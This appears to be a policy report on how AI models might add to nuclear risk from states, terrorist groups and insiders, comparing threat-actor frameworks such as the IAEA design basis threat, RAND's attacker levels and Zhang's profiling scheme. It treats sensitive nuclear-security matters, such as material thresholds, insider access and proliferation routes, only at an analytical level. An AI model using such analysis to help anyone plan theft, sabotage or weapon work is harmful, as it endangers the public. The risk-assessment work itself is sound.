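# State, terrorist and insider threats in AI-enabled nuclear risk

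## Nuclear outcomes, threat actors and AI assistance

AI-enabled nuclear risk is the risk that a person, group or government uses an AI model to cause a nuclear harm that would otherwise have been harder or impossible for them to cause. Discussion of this risk often focuses on whether a model helps someone get a nuclear weapon. The answer depends on whether that person or group is a government, a terrorist cell or an employee of a nuclear plant.

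A government can recruit physicists, build plants and spend a decade on a weapons program. An AI model's explanation of nuclear physics adds little to what its scientists know, so help with saving time or hiding the work from inspectors would matter more. A terrorist cell might learn a great deal from the same explanation and still lack the material for a weapon. A nuclear plant employee may not want a weapon at all, but already has access to the plant and could damage it or steal from it. An assessment limited to whether AI helps people build weapons would miss both of these harms.

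A threat actor is any person, group or government that might deliberately cause such harm. Some states are proliferators, which seek nuclear weapons they do not have, and some might interfere with a rival's existing forces. Non-state actors are groups or individuals not acting for a government. Insiders are people whose authorised access could be used to cause harm, with or without their knowledge.

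### Nuclear outcomes

"Nuclear risk" covers at least six outcomes, and an actor able to bring about one of them may have no prospect of another.

The largest undertaking is a state weapon programme, an effort to make nuclear weapons and the material for them. It takes years, and the state usually wants to keep it secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) therefore models the effect of AI and other new technologies as a race between the state's means of hiding its programme and others' means of detecting it. Its simulations suggest that uneven progress between the two could increase uncertainty about who is building what.

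Theft of weapon-usable material counts as a nuclear outcome even without a detonation, because it removes the main obstacle to building a bomb. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that nuclear security experts at the Forum's workshops consistently ranked sabotage and the theft of such material as the gravest dangers at civilian sites.

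An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear explosive made outside a state weapon programme. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond a non-state actor but that a crude device may not be. In the chapter *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), the US National Academies expect such a device to be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable explosive yield. In a major city it could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The Academies consider the theft of a complete weapon from a state highly unlikely. They add that thieves who could not get past the weapon's built-in controls might try to recover the material inside to make an improvised device.

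Sabotage is a deliberate act against a nuclear facility meant to cause a harmful release of radiation. It does not require an explosive chain reaction. Lackner and Kara limit their study to releases with "unacceptable radiological consequences". Each state sets its own threshold for these, which generally means harm to people beyond the facility's perimeter. The same event could therefore count as high-consequence sabotage in one country but not in another.

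Radioactive material can also do harm without an attack on a plant or a nuclear explosion. A radiological dispersal device, or "dirty bomb", spreads the kind of radioactive material that hospitals and industry use. This material is more widely available than weapon-usable material and often less well guarded, so the National Academies rate dispersal as more probable than an improvised nuclear device. A dirty bomb would do far less damage than a nuclear explosion, but it could close several city blocks for a long and expensive clean-up, cause considerable fear and possibly kill some people. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told Russian television where in a Moscow park to find a small explosive package containing radioactive caesium. Nobody set it off, but the threat still drew wide attention.

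Interference with another state's nuclear command or warning systems differs from other nuclear threats because the weapons already exist, so the actor does not need to acquire any. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026), the yearly estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the total at about 12,187 weapons in nine states, with 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles. Leaders learn of an attack and send orders to these forces through networks called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The US system exists to keep deterrence credible under the most extreme conditions, according to *On the Precipice* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). An adversary who corrupted the information in the system might provoke retaliation for an attack that never happened, or make a president doubt reports of a real one.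 Interviewees raised both possibilities in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), a study by Shaw, Williams and colleagues for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Scholars disagree about how likely such interference is to end in nuclear use. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) distinguishes three routes to it: deliberate use, unintended escalation from a conventional war, and accident. Most analyses conclude that cyber operations make nuclear use more likely, but researchers who study past cyber operations find little escalation of any kind, and some extend that finding to nuclear crises. Schneider argues that far too much of this literature rests on unfounded hypotheses about what attackers can do and how leaders would respond. According to a paper published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2020), most nuclear-armed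 states have some ability to attack command systems by cyber means, but gaining remote access and keeping covert control are very difficult. No nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945, so there is no case against which to test either view.

Older lists of outcomes are shorter. Ferguson and Potter's *The Four Faces of Nuclear Terrorism* lists four: detonating a stolen weapon, building a crude weapon from stolen or purchased material, attacking a nuclear installation, and dispersing radioactive material. It covers only what terrorists might do, so it leaves out state programmes and interference with command systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* points out that much academic work on AI concentrates instead on command systems and escalation between states. The Frontier Model Forum's workshops covered only theft and sabotage at civilian sites. Authors who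 reach opposite conclusions about "AI and nuclear risk" may therefore be assessing different outcomes rather than disagreeing.

### Weapon-usable material and Category I

Weapon-usable material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a form and quantity that could serve in a nuclear explosive. Uranium is common, but only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the necessary chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share, to at least 20 per cent in highly enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature; reactors produce it, and a separate plant must then extract it from the used fuel. Producing either material therefore takes demanding industrial work. According to an earlier National Academies volume, the facilities involved have quite visible signatures, so other governments have a fair chance of noticing them.

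The world nevertheless holds a large amount of fissile material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The material is scarce in the sense that a few governments hold nearly all of it. States without nuclear weapons account for about 4 tonnes of the uranium and own about 47 tonnes of the plutonium, together less than 3 per cent of the total. Anyone outside a handful of governments and their contractors would have to make such material or take it from someone who guards it.

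International law ties the strength of that guard to the kind and amount of material. The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states adopted in 1979 and extended in 2005 to cover sabotage and facilities. Its highest class, Category I, begins at the following quantities, given in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005):

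- 2 kilograms of plutonium;
- 5 kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more;
- 2 kilograms of uranium-233, a rarer variety.

In each case the material must be unirradiated, which broadly excludes used reactor fuel. The figures are thresholds for the strictest protection, not estimates of how much material a weapon requires. During international transport, for instance, anyone storing Category I material must keep it in a guarded area open only to people "whose trustworthiness has been determined", with response forces in close contact. Lackner and Kara describe Category I as the class that could lead most directly to an improvised nuclear weapon, so they and the Frontier Model Forum use it to identify the thefts that concern them most.

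The Convention applies to material in peaceful use and deliberately excludes anything that a state retains for military purposes. This leaves a large gap, since IPFM estimates that about 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are in weapons or available for weapon programmes. The preamble records an understanding that states protect military material stringently, and leaves that protection to them.

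### Uplift, baseline and practical knowledge

Uplift is how much an AI model increases an actor's ability compared with the tools the actor would otherwise have (the baseline). A model may give a correct and alarming answer, but if a textbook or search engine gives the same answer just as easily, the uplift is close to zero.

The choice of baseline affects how much uplift a comparison finds. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses employees of AI companies who might misuse unreleased models. It proposes controlled experiments on expert-level help that compare such a model with publicly available models and other sources of information. It covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but the same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. This baseline changes whenever a company releases a new model. Each model may therefore show little uplift over the previous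 one, even if the series as a whole gives an actor much more help than a library and a search engine would.

The same problem came up among the nuclear specialists whom Lackner and Kara consulted. They worried most that a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable at a given time) could draw useful conclusions from public documents on nuclear facilities that are too numerous and too technical for most people to digest unaided. Some of the specialists replied that earlier software could already sift large amounts of data quickly. Both points can be true, because the first compares the model with an unaided person and the second compares it with earlier software.

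The baseline also depends on the actor. A state already has its own laboratories and intelligence services, and a plant employee has years of familiarity with the site. A terrorist cell has fewer of these resources than either, so it stands to gain more from information an AI provides. A single uplift figure for "a user" would average over actors with very different starting points.

Ability requires more than information. A language model can repeat explicit knowledge, which can be written down, but people gain tacit knowledge by doing a job, usually alongside someone skilled at it. Examples include sensing that an instrument is reading wrongly and knowing which step of a written procedure tends to fail. Some specialists told Shaw and colleagues that AI could make tacit knowledge more accessible, or speed up research by identifying dead ends. They may be right, but this is opinion gathered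 in 32 interviews rather than an experimental result, and Shaw and colleagues present a range of views without claiming a consensus.

Beyond knowledge of either kind, an actor needs people, money, equipment, time and access to the material or the facility. The 2006 review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* lists a terrorist group's requirements as the motive, the fissile material, the design information and expertise, and a way to bring the device to its target. Text from an AI model is most relevant to the expertise. The essay also argues that Ferguson and Potter, among others, understate how hard it would be to obtain material and build a device. How much AI could help with construction depends on this question. A model can add little if, as some analysts hold, construction is fairly easy once a group has the material. It would matter more if construction is hard mainly for lack of practical skill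 and the model really conveyed that skill. Either way, the group must first get the material, which recent assessments agree is the greater obstacle.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers can often identify specific knowledge in biology or chemistry that is dangerous in itself, but in nuclear security it is difficult to identify knowledge that does harm apart from a threat to a guarded site. The Forum therefore suggests that strengthening the sites may deserve more effort than restricting the models.

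### Classified evidence

Much of the evidence that would settle these questions is secret. Governments classify weapon design information, and the amended Convention calls on them to keep confidential anything whose disclosure could weaken the security of nuclear material or facilities. The design basis threat, the official description of the adversaries a facility must be able to resist, is generally confidential too. This secrecy is also a defence, because attackers find it harder to plan around security arrangements they do not know.

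According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers who lack realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities struggle to work out how harm would occur, design tests for it, or decide what level of capability should cause alarm. To get round this, the Forum leaves weapon development aside and concentrates on the security of material and facilities, where it thinks the problem "can be effectively avoided". That seems too hopeful, because the Forum later notes in the same document that much of the critical information on security protocols and facility vulnerabilities is also sensitive or classified. With this change of focus, researchers don't have to handle weapon designs, but they depend on what site operators are willing to tell them.

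Public researchers have to rely on estimates and expert opinion. SIPRI finds that nuclear-armed states are becoming less open, and it bases its warhead counts mainly on observed force structures and the amount of fissile material that states are believed to have produced. Its chapter also includes IPFM's estimates of fissile material, so agreement between the two organisations is weaker confirmation than it appears. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum's update and Lackner and Kara's report both came from one series of workshops in 2025, which the Forum funded, so their shared conclusions are the judgement of one group of experts.

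A published finding that a model gives little nuclear uplift covers only the questions its testers could ask. They may have lacked clearance to write the most revealing questions or permission to publish the answers. Lackner and Kara recommend regular informal meetings where nuclear security specialists and AI developers can exchange sensitive information without attribution. Such meetings would probably improve the tests, but the public would still have to trust much of the reasoning behind them without seeing it.

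## How analysts define and separate threat actors

Uplift depends on who is using the model, so a test of it needs to specify the user. Analysts describe users in at least three ways. Nuclear regulators write a design basis threat for the sites they oversee. Researchers at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, rank attackers on AI companies in five levels. James Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rates an actor on six attributes. None of these methods was designed to measure nuclear uplift, and each omits something needed to measure it.

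### The design basis threat

Under the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a state should base its protection of nuclear sites on its own current evaluation of the threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, publishes non-binding advice on how to do this. Its current guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, replaced a 2009 version in 2021 and covers cyber-attacks more fully.

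The IAEA describes an adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities. Motivation is the reason for acting, such as money, politics, ideology, a grievance or coercion. Intent is the adversary's objective, which may be to take material, obtain sensitive information, damage a facility or embarrass its operator. Capabilities include the number of people, their organisation, skills and equipment, and any access they have to the site or its computers.

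A government first assigns responsibilities to agencies and operators. The agencies then carry out a national threat assessment, using intelligence, police and customs records, operator reports and past incidents, including some outside the nuclear industry. They judge how far to trust each item and discard what is not credible. They also consider capabilities that an adversary could plausibly have but has never shown, since a security system built only against known threats might fail against new ones. The assessment describes who might attack, and a later stage covers how.

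Officials next turn the assessment into a design basis threat. They identify the targets where an attack could cause unacceptable radiological consequences, and ask which adversaries are capable of causing them. They may drop an adversary that lacks the capability, but not one that is capable and would be stopped only by existing fences and guards, since an operator might later remove those measures if the design basis threat no longer called for them. Officials then consider whether each capable adversary has a motive or intention to attack. The IAEA advises caution about excluding a highly capable adversary for lack of motive alone, and asks officials to record their reasons so they can reconsider if new information arrives.

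The officials sort the remaining adversaries into types. They may call these "terrorists", "criminals" or "extremists" for convenience, but the IAEA wants them to define each type by its attributes. A real adversary must also be able to have all of those attributes together. Combining one group's numbers with another's skills and a third's funding into a single opponent would be a mistake.

A design basis threat is partly a policy decision about how much risk a country will accept. At this stage, officials may raise the assumed capabilities to allow for gaps in the intelligence or to maintain public confidence, or lower them because the money for security could be used to reduce other dangers. Finally, they adapt the description to a particular site or transport route, consult the other agencies and operators, and settle the text.

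The government sets a level of capability above which it takes the main responsibility for defence, because an operator may not have the resources. The design basis threat covers only adversaries below that level. The IAEA does not specify where foreign states fall, but a serious military or intelligence operation would probably exceed what most governments expect a power company to defeat. The absence of foreign states from a design basis threat is therefore not evidence that they pose little danger.

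The IAEA suggests that states consider using design basis threats for the theft of Category I material and for sabotage with severe consequences. The operator of such a site designs its own security and has to show that it would work against the adversaries described in the design basis threat. For less dangerous material, a regulator can use a simpler document, called a representative threat statement, to write fixed rules. Operators follow these rules without seeing the threat information.

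This method is the most complete of the three because it covers motives and objectives as well as resources, but it deals only with theft and sabotage involving regulated material and facilities. A government that builds weapons in its own plants does not appear as an adversary in its own design basis threat, and the method does not cover interference with another country's command systems. The guide predates the current generation of AI models, but the IAEA suggests reviewing the assessment periodically, for example every 12 to 18 months, and considering new capabilities even if they have no known nuclear connection. A regulator could use such a review to ask whether AI assistance changes the knowledge it should assume an adversary has.

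### RAND's five levels of attacker

AI companies have a similar problem in protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level is a rough upper limit on the resources available to a single operation.

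| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
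| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND recognised that attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and existing access, but deliberately reduced these differences to a single five-level scale. Each level includes the capacities of every level below it. RAND ranked attackers this way because companies and policymakers want to match increasingly dangerous models with increasingly strict security. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later used the same five levels to work out how companies could protect the research know-how behind their models.

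The OC levels classify operations rather than actors, so one state can operate at several levels. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The same countries can also run cheap operations of the kind a lone professional could manage. Analysts therefore cannot infer how much skill or money went into an attack just from knowing that a government was behind it.

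RAND's treatment of insiders is the hardest part of its classification to apply to nuclear risk. Its OC3 category includes both a disgruntled employee and ten professional hackers with $1 million. The employee starts with access to the company, which the hackers lack, but has far fewer resources. According to the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

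That is a sensible way to plan a security budget, but it is less useful for estimating what an AI model adds. An outside group may need help getting in, while an employee already has access and may need help with a technical question outside their own job. Anyone testing "OC3 users" would have to choose one or the other.

The single scale also doesn't work within OC3, because the hackers and the employee each have something the other lacks. RAND scored the feasibility of each kind of attack at each level using whichever actor at that level was best at it. Taken together, the OC3 scores describe someone with an employee's access and a criminal group's tools. A company may well want to prepare for both, but the IAEA tells officials to avoid this sort of composite when they describe a single adversary.

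RAND also chose the amounts of money and time for a different crime, the theft of a computer file. A budget of $1 million can support a formidable hacking group, but analysts cannot infer from it whether the same people could obtain or handle nuclear material.

### Zhang's six attributes

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) separates most of the factors that RAND combined. Zhang wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled once released. Under Zhang's approach, a developer would write down which actor it was worried about before testing a model, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see the results. According to Zhang's survey, developers' existing safety policies often describe these actors vaguely or not at all.

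The profile has six attributes with 29 tiers between them.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| AI skill ("technical sophistication") | *Basic*: writes prompts in existing products. *Intermediate*: runs its own copy of a model. *Advanced*: builds tools and workflows around models. *Expert*: alters a model's weights. *Pioneer*: achieves what the field thought impossible. |
| Prior domain knowledge | *Uninformed*: has no relevant knowledge. *Aware*: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol. *Educated*: can plan an approach. *Skilled*: can do the work and solve problems independently. *Authoritative*: has intuitive mastery. |
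| Organisational capacity | *Siloed*: one person or a cluster of two to four. *Group*: about 4 to 12 people with informal leadership. *Specialized*: 12 to 30 with defined roles. *Structured*: 30 to 100 under central command. *Institutional*: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members. |
| Operational infrastructure | *General*: resources open to the public. *Privileged*: restricted resources that someone else controls. *Dedicated*: purpose-built resources of its own. *Extensive*: large facilities that it can sustain. |
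| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; $1,000 to $50,000; $50,000 to $1 million; $1 million to $10 million; over $10 million. |
| Time horizon | Under a day; a day to a week; a week to a month; one to six months; over six months. |

The evidence behind these tiers is uneven. Zhang based the money tiers on the cost of real attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices. Zhang based the time tiers on data about how long terrorists in the United States prepared and how long hackers stay in a network before anyone notices. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation. The domain knowledge tiers rest on theories of how people acquire skill.

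Zhang checked the finished scheme against a published list of criteria for a good taxonomy, but reports no trial in which several people rated the same actor. The two worked examples suggest that raters would disagree. Zhang describes a radicalised microbiology researcher as having little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products, yet gives the researcher the Intermediate rating, which is for people who run their own models. A criminal hacking group gets the Dedicated rating, which is for actors that own their infrastructure, although this group rents it.

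The examples still support separating the attributes. The researcher already knows the science and would mostly want help with planning. The hackers have better tools but know little about their target, so they would mostly want information about it. An analyst who rated both "moderately capable" might use the same test for both, though it would suit only one of them.

### Profiles of three nuclear actors

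Zhang offers no nuclear example. The ratings below are illustrative judgements that apply the scheme to three invented actors. The proliferator is a state that has a civil nuclear industry but has never built a nuclear weapon. The cell has five members who have read about nuclear matters but have no training. The employee is an experienced technician at a nuclear site who acts alone.

| Attribute | Proliferator | Small cell | Site employee |
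|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill | Expert | Basic | Basic |
| Prior domain knowledge | Skilled | Aware | Skilled |
| Organisational capacity | Institutional | Group | Siloed |
| Operational infrastructure | Extensive | General | Privileged |
| Financial capacity | Over $10 million | $1,000 to $50,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Over six months | One to six months | Over six months |

The cell is in the bottom two tiers for everything except time. The employee has even less money and nobody to work with, but has knowledge and access that the cell lacks. The proliferator is at or near the top of every row. Zhang recommends matching the test to such ratings, for instance by letting testers modify a model only if the actor could do so. In a test for the proliferator, a team of specialists would then use a modified model for months, while in a test for the employee, one technician would use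 an ordinary chatbot.

The table omits the employee's objective. Zhang limited the scheme to capacities, and there are reasonable grounds for leaving out motive, since a developer cannot know the motives of everyone who will download its model and the IAEA warns against relying too heavily on judgements about motive. But a developer still needs to specify the objective when designing a test, even if it ignores why the employee turned against the site. Stealing material, damaging equipment and copying documents each take different knowledge, so the developer has to decide which one the employee is attempting before it can choose the questions.

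The domain knowledge rating also depends on the objective. Zhang treats "nuclear" as one domain, but the technician, who is certainly Skilled at running the plant, may be Uninformed about weapons. The model would have a small gap in knowledge to fill if the objective is sabotage, and a very large one if it is an improvised nuclear device.

Zhang's top money tier covers all spending above $10 million, so it groups some terrorist programmes with state weapon programmes. Zhang's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that spent about $69 million in 2026 prices on its sarin programme and attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas in 1995. RAND's highest level, by comparison, allows up to $1 billion for one cyber operation, a hundred times the threshold for Zhang's top tier. Zhang describes that tier as a preliminary attempt because so few expensive operations have left usable records.

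The time tiers stop distinguishing between actors even sooner, because the top tier begins at six months. Of the 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates that Zhang cites, a quarter involved 286 days or more of planning. The top tier therefore covers a good part of ordinary terrorist planning as well as weapon programmes that last a decade. A large sect and a national programme could receive the same ratings for money, time and organisation. The difference between them matters a great deal for uplift, because a national programme can train its own specialists and wait for them, while a sect has to rely on the people it can recruit.

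The scheme covers insiders only through the Privileged tier, which includes any restricted resource that an actor can use but does not control. This puts a student with a key to a university laboratory in the same tier as a guard at a plutonium store. The order of the tiers is also misleading, because it ranks owning a large facility (Dedicated and Extensive) above having access to someone else's. For stealing material from a particular site, the guard's pass may be more useful than an entire enrichment plant abroad. RAND's scale has the same flaw, because access to a specific place does not increase steadily with an actor's wealth or size.

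### An employee working for a foreign government

A technician at a nuclear site who secretly works for another country's government is an insider, because the technician has authorised access. The technician's work is also a state operation, because the foreign government directs it. If that government wants the technician to damage the plant and frighten the public into a political concession, many people would also call the operation terrorism.

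All three labels can apply to the same actor because "state" describes who directs the actor, "terrorist" describes what the violence is for, and "insider" describes where the actor works from. An employee who sabotages a plant for a political cause without state involvement is both an insider and a terrorist. A government that disrupts a rival's warning systems from abroad is a state actor but not an insider. A criminal gang that breaks in and steals material to sell fits none of the three labels, although the IAEA includes criminals among the adversaries a state should consider.

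The technician is an awkward case for each method. The IAEA asks states to consider collusion between insiders and outsiders, so a design basis threat can include an employee with outside help. But the foreign government's full resources may exceed what the operator has to defend against. The operator would then supervise its staff while the security services looked for the foreign handler, and neither would have the whole case unless they shared information.

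On RAND's scale, an employee acting alone belongs in OC3 and an intelligence agency's operation belongs in OC4 or OC5. When the agency works through the employee, the higher level is the better answer because RAND rates the operation as a whole, but that level doesn't show that the operation depends on one person's access. Zhang's scheme would produce either the employee's profile, which omits the government's money and specialists, or the government's profile, which omits the employee's pass. Zhang allows a range of tiers where a rating is uncertain, but here the ratings are known and belong to two parties who have combined their resources.

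Whether a technician acts alone or for a foreign government affects the estimate of uplift, even if the job is the same. A technician acting alone who asks an AI model about an unfamiliar system may have nobody else to ask. One working for a foreign government can ask that government's engineers, so the model probably adds less. It might still add something, since each contact with a handler risks discovery. A test comparing plant technicians who have a model with those who have only a search engine would therefore give a fair estimate for the lone employee but probably too high an estimate for the agent.

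Cyber security specialists can already record this kind of case in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about attackers. It has separate fields for an actor's type (such as criminal or terrorist), role (such as agent, director or sponsor) and sophistication. Analysts could list the technician as an agent and the government as a sponsor, without having to choose between them. Zhang points out that the fields mainly serve as labels for sharing intelligence and do not give evaluators a graded scale. They do show who directs whom, which Zhang's six attributes leave out.

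### The case for categories and the case for profiles

Broad categories are still useful, partly because institutions divide their work along similar lines. Inspectors and foreign ministries deal with proliferators, police and intelligence services deal with terrorist groups, and site operators supervise their own staff. An operator who hears "insider" knows to look at vetting and supervision, while a list of six ratings would take some interpretation. A common description also helps a regulator treat sites consistently. The IAEA fact sheet *Design Basis Threat* adds that the method helps keep protection effective without making it excessive.

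Profiles are better for comparing tests. Two companies might both report little uplift for "terrorists" even though one tested students for an afternoon and the other tested specialists for a month. Zhang argues that such results are not comparable because the companies are measuring change from different starting points, and that readers may not notice. Completed profiles would show the difference. They would also let testers vary one attribute, such as money, while holding the others constant, and describe someone who is strong in one respect and weak in the rest.

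The drawback of this flexibility is the number of possible actors. Six attributes with 29 tiers in total give 12,500 combinations, and no developer could test more than a handful. Somebody has to decide which combinations are plausible and which would be dangerous, and that depends on what different actors might want to do. Zhang's scheme does not record actors' intentions, so it cannot replace a threat assessment.

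The IAEA gives a type of actor a familiar label and then defines it by its attributes, which is a workable compromise. An AI developer could do the same for nuclear risk by stating who directs the actor, what the actor is trying to do and what access they have to which kind of site, and then adding Zhang's ratings. The money and time scales would need more tiers at the top to separate a sect from a national programme.

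Governments generally keep their design basis threats confidential, so developers cannot simply borrow them. For AI evaluations, Zhang proposes a public register of actor profiles and test results with the dangerous details removed. This is partly compatible with government secrecy, because a profile of five people with $50,000 and six months reveals nothing about any particular site, and a developer could publish it safely. Officials who know a real site's defences would have to judge whether five such people could succeed against it.

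## States: new weapon programmes and existing arsenals

Foreign governments mostly fall outside design basis threats, although they have more money, people and time than any other threat actor. How a government might use an AI model depends on whether it already has nuclear weapons. A state seeking its first weapon still has to produce the nuclear material, design the weapon and run the organisation that builds it, usually in secret. A nuclear-armed state has already done this, but it might use AI to develop new warheads, or to mislead a rival's leaders and disrupt the systems they rely on in a crisis.

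### What proliferators want and what stops them

Governments have sought nuclear weapons for security (for example, to deter an invasion), for the status they associate with the existing nuclear powers, and for domestic political reasons. Some want only the option of building a weapon later. A government that acquires a weapon for deterrence has little reason to pass it to a terrorist group, because the weapon is too valuable to give away lightly.

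*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, explains hedging, hiding and sprinting, which the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes as ways of pursuing a nuclear weapon. A hedging state builds up a lawful civil nuclear industry and postpones the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state works in secret and hopes to reveal its arsenal only once it is finished. A sprinting state moves as fast as it can and accepts that others will notice. States can change strategy, for instance by starting to sprint when they fear exposure.

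States would use AI differently depending on their strategy. A hedger can openly ask a model for help with reactor engineering, because its civil industry needs the same help. A hider would value anything that reduces the number of people and purchases that might reveal its programme. A sprinter would use AI mainly to save time.

The first constraint on a new weapon programme is fissile material, although interviewees told Shaw and colleagues that producing it has become somewhat easier. Modern enrichment costs less, uses less energy and is harder to detect than older methods. A weapon programme also needs far less enrichment capacity than a civil power programme, so a fairly small hidden plant could be enough. The same interviewees stressed that creating and maintaining a nuclear weapons enterprise is difficult, even with the right technology.

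Other governments add further obstacles. Export controls restrict the sale of specialised equipment, and sanctions impose economic costs on states that are caught. IAEA inspectors visit declared civil sites, check operating records and install seals and cameras, while national intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites. If these measures fail, an adversary may attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

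These obstacles reinforce one another. A government that hides its programme cannot recruit openly, has to buy through intermediaries and may have to spread the work over several small sites, all of which makes the programme slower and harder to manage.

### Where past programmes had difficulty

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a country could get in designing one without secret information. The laboratory hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. It asked them to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources, with some computing and technical support. They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work.

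The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published the declassified records. One participant called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project". The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. Much of the record is still secret, so outsiders cannot check how the laboratory reached that judgement.

The physicists produced a design on paper. They did not have to make fissile material, manufacture components, run a large organisation or hide from anyone. The experiment showed that a small, well-trained team could do the design work for a weapon programme, but it provides little evidence about the other parts.

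It also suggests a limit on how much AI could help a state with a first, basic design. If three new physicists did that work in about three person-years in the 1960s, a model that did all of it would save about that much labour, which is a small part of a programme that employs thousands of people for a decade. The saving could be larger for a more demanding design, such as a warhead that must fit on a missile and work reliably without a test explosion.

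The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that the main difficulty in building nuclear weapons is management. In his account, projects succeed when scientists and engineers have enough professional freedom to organise their own work and report problems honestly. They slow down or fail when rulers reward loyalty, impose unrealistic deadlines and interfere in technical decisions. Hymans uses this to explain why programmes that began after about 1970 have generally taken longer and failed more often than earlier ones. A shortage of information is a poor explanation for the slowdown, because more of the science was public by then.

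Iraq is one of Hymans's main examples. Saddam Hussein's government spent heavily on a secret programme in the 1980s, and international inspectors largely missed it. Iraq still had no weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991. Hymans blames bad management for much of the delay, but this is hard to prove because nobody knows what Iraq would have achieved in a few more years without the war.

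Libya is the closest past case to a state acquiring expert knowledge without enough experts of its own. A.Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had helped build Pakistan's enrichment programme, ran a black-market network that sold nuclear technology to other governments. Libya bought enrichment equipment and weapon design documents from it. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for the programme, and Libya gave the programme up two months later, with much of the equipment still in its packaging.

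Unlike a set of drawings, an AI model could have answered the Libyan engineers' questions, and it might have helped them install equipment they did not understand. It would not have hidden the ship or given Libya experienced technicians or a reliable manufacturing industry.

North Korea is the main counterexample to the view that the success of a weapon programme depends on how well it is managed. It is poor, isolated and under highly personal rule, yet it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and now has an arsenal. Bad government evidently doesn't make success impossible, especially if a state will tolerate decades of sanctions.

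Iran's difficulties have come more from exposure. In 2002 the world learned of its undeclared enrichment and heavy water facilities. Iran then built a large enrichment industry under inspection while denying that it wanted a weapon, which looks like a change from hiding its programme to keeping the option of a weapon open. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities. UN sanctions lifted under a 2015 agreement returned that September at the request of Britain, France and Germany.

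It is unclear how much of Iran's material was at the sites that the two countries bombed. A March 2026 analysis of satellite images in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) suggests that Iran could have moved up to 540 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly its whole stock, to an underground complex at Isfahan before the bombing. One image, taken on 9 June 2025, shows a truck with 18 containers outside the complex. According to the analysis, the containers probably held enriched uranium, but the image cannot confirm this.

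Iran already had the technical knowledge, so AI could probably have helped it most with concealment.

### Three premises about AI and proliferation

The argument that AI helps proliferators depends on three premises: expertise is scarce, AI can substitute for it, and this help speeds up a programme or makes it easier to hide. If expertise is already plentiful, for example, AI's ability to replace it makes little difference.

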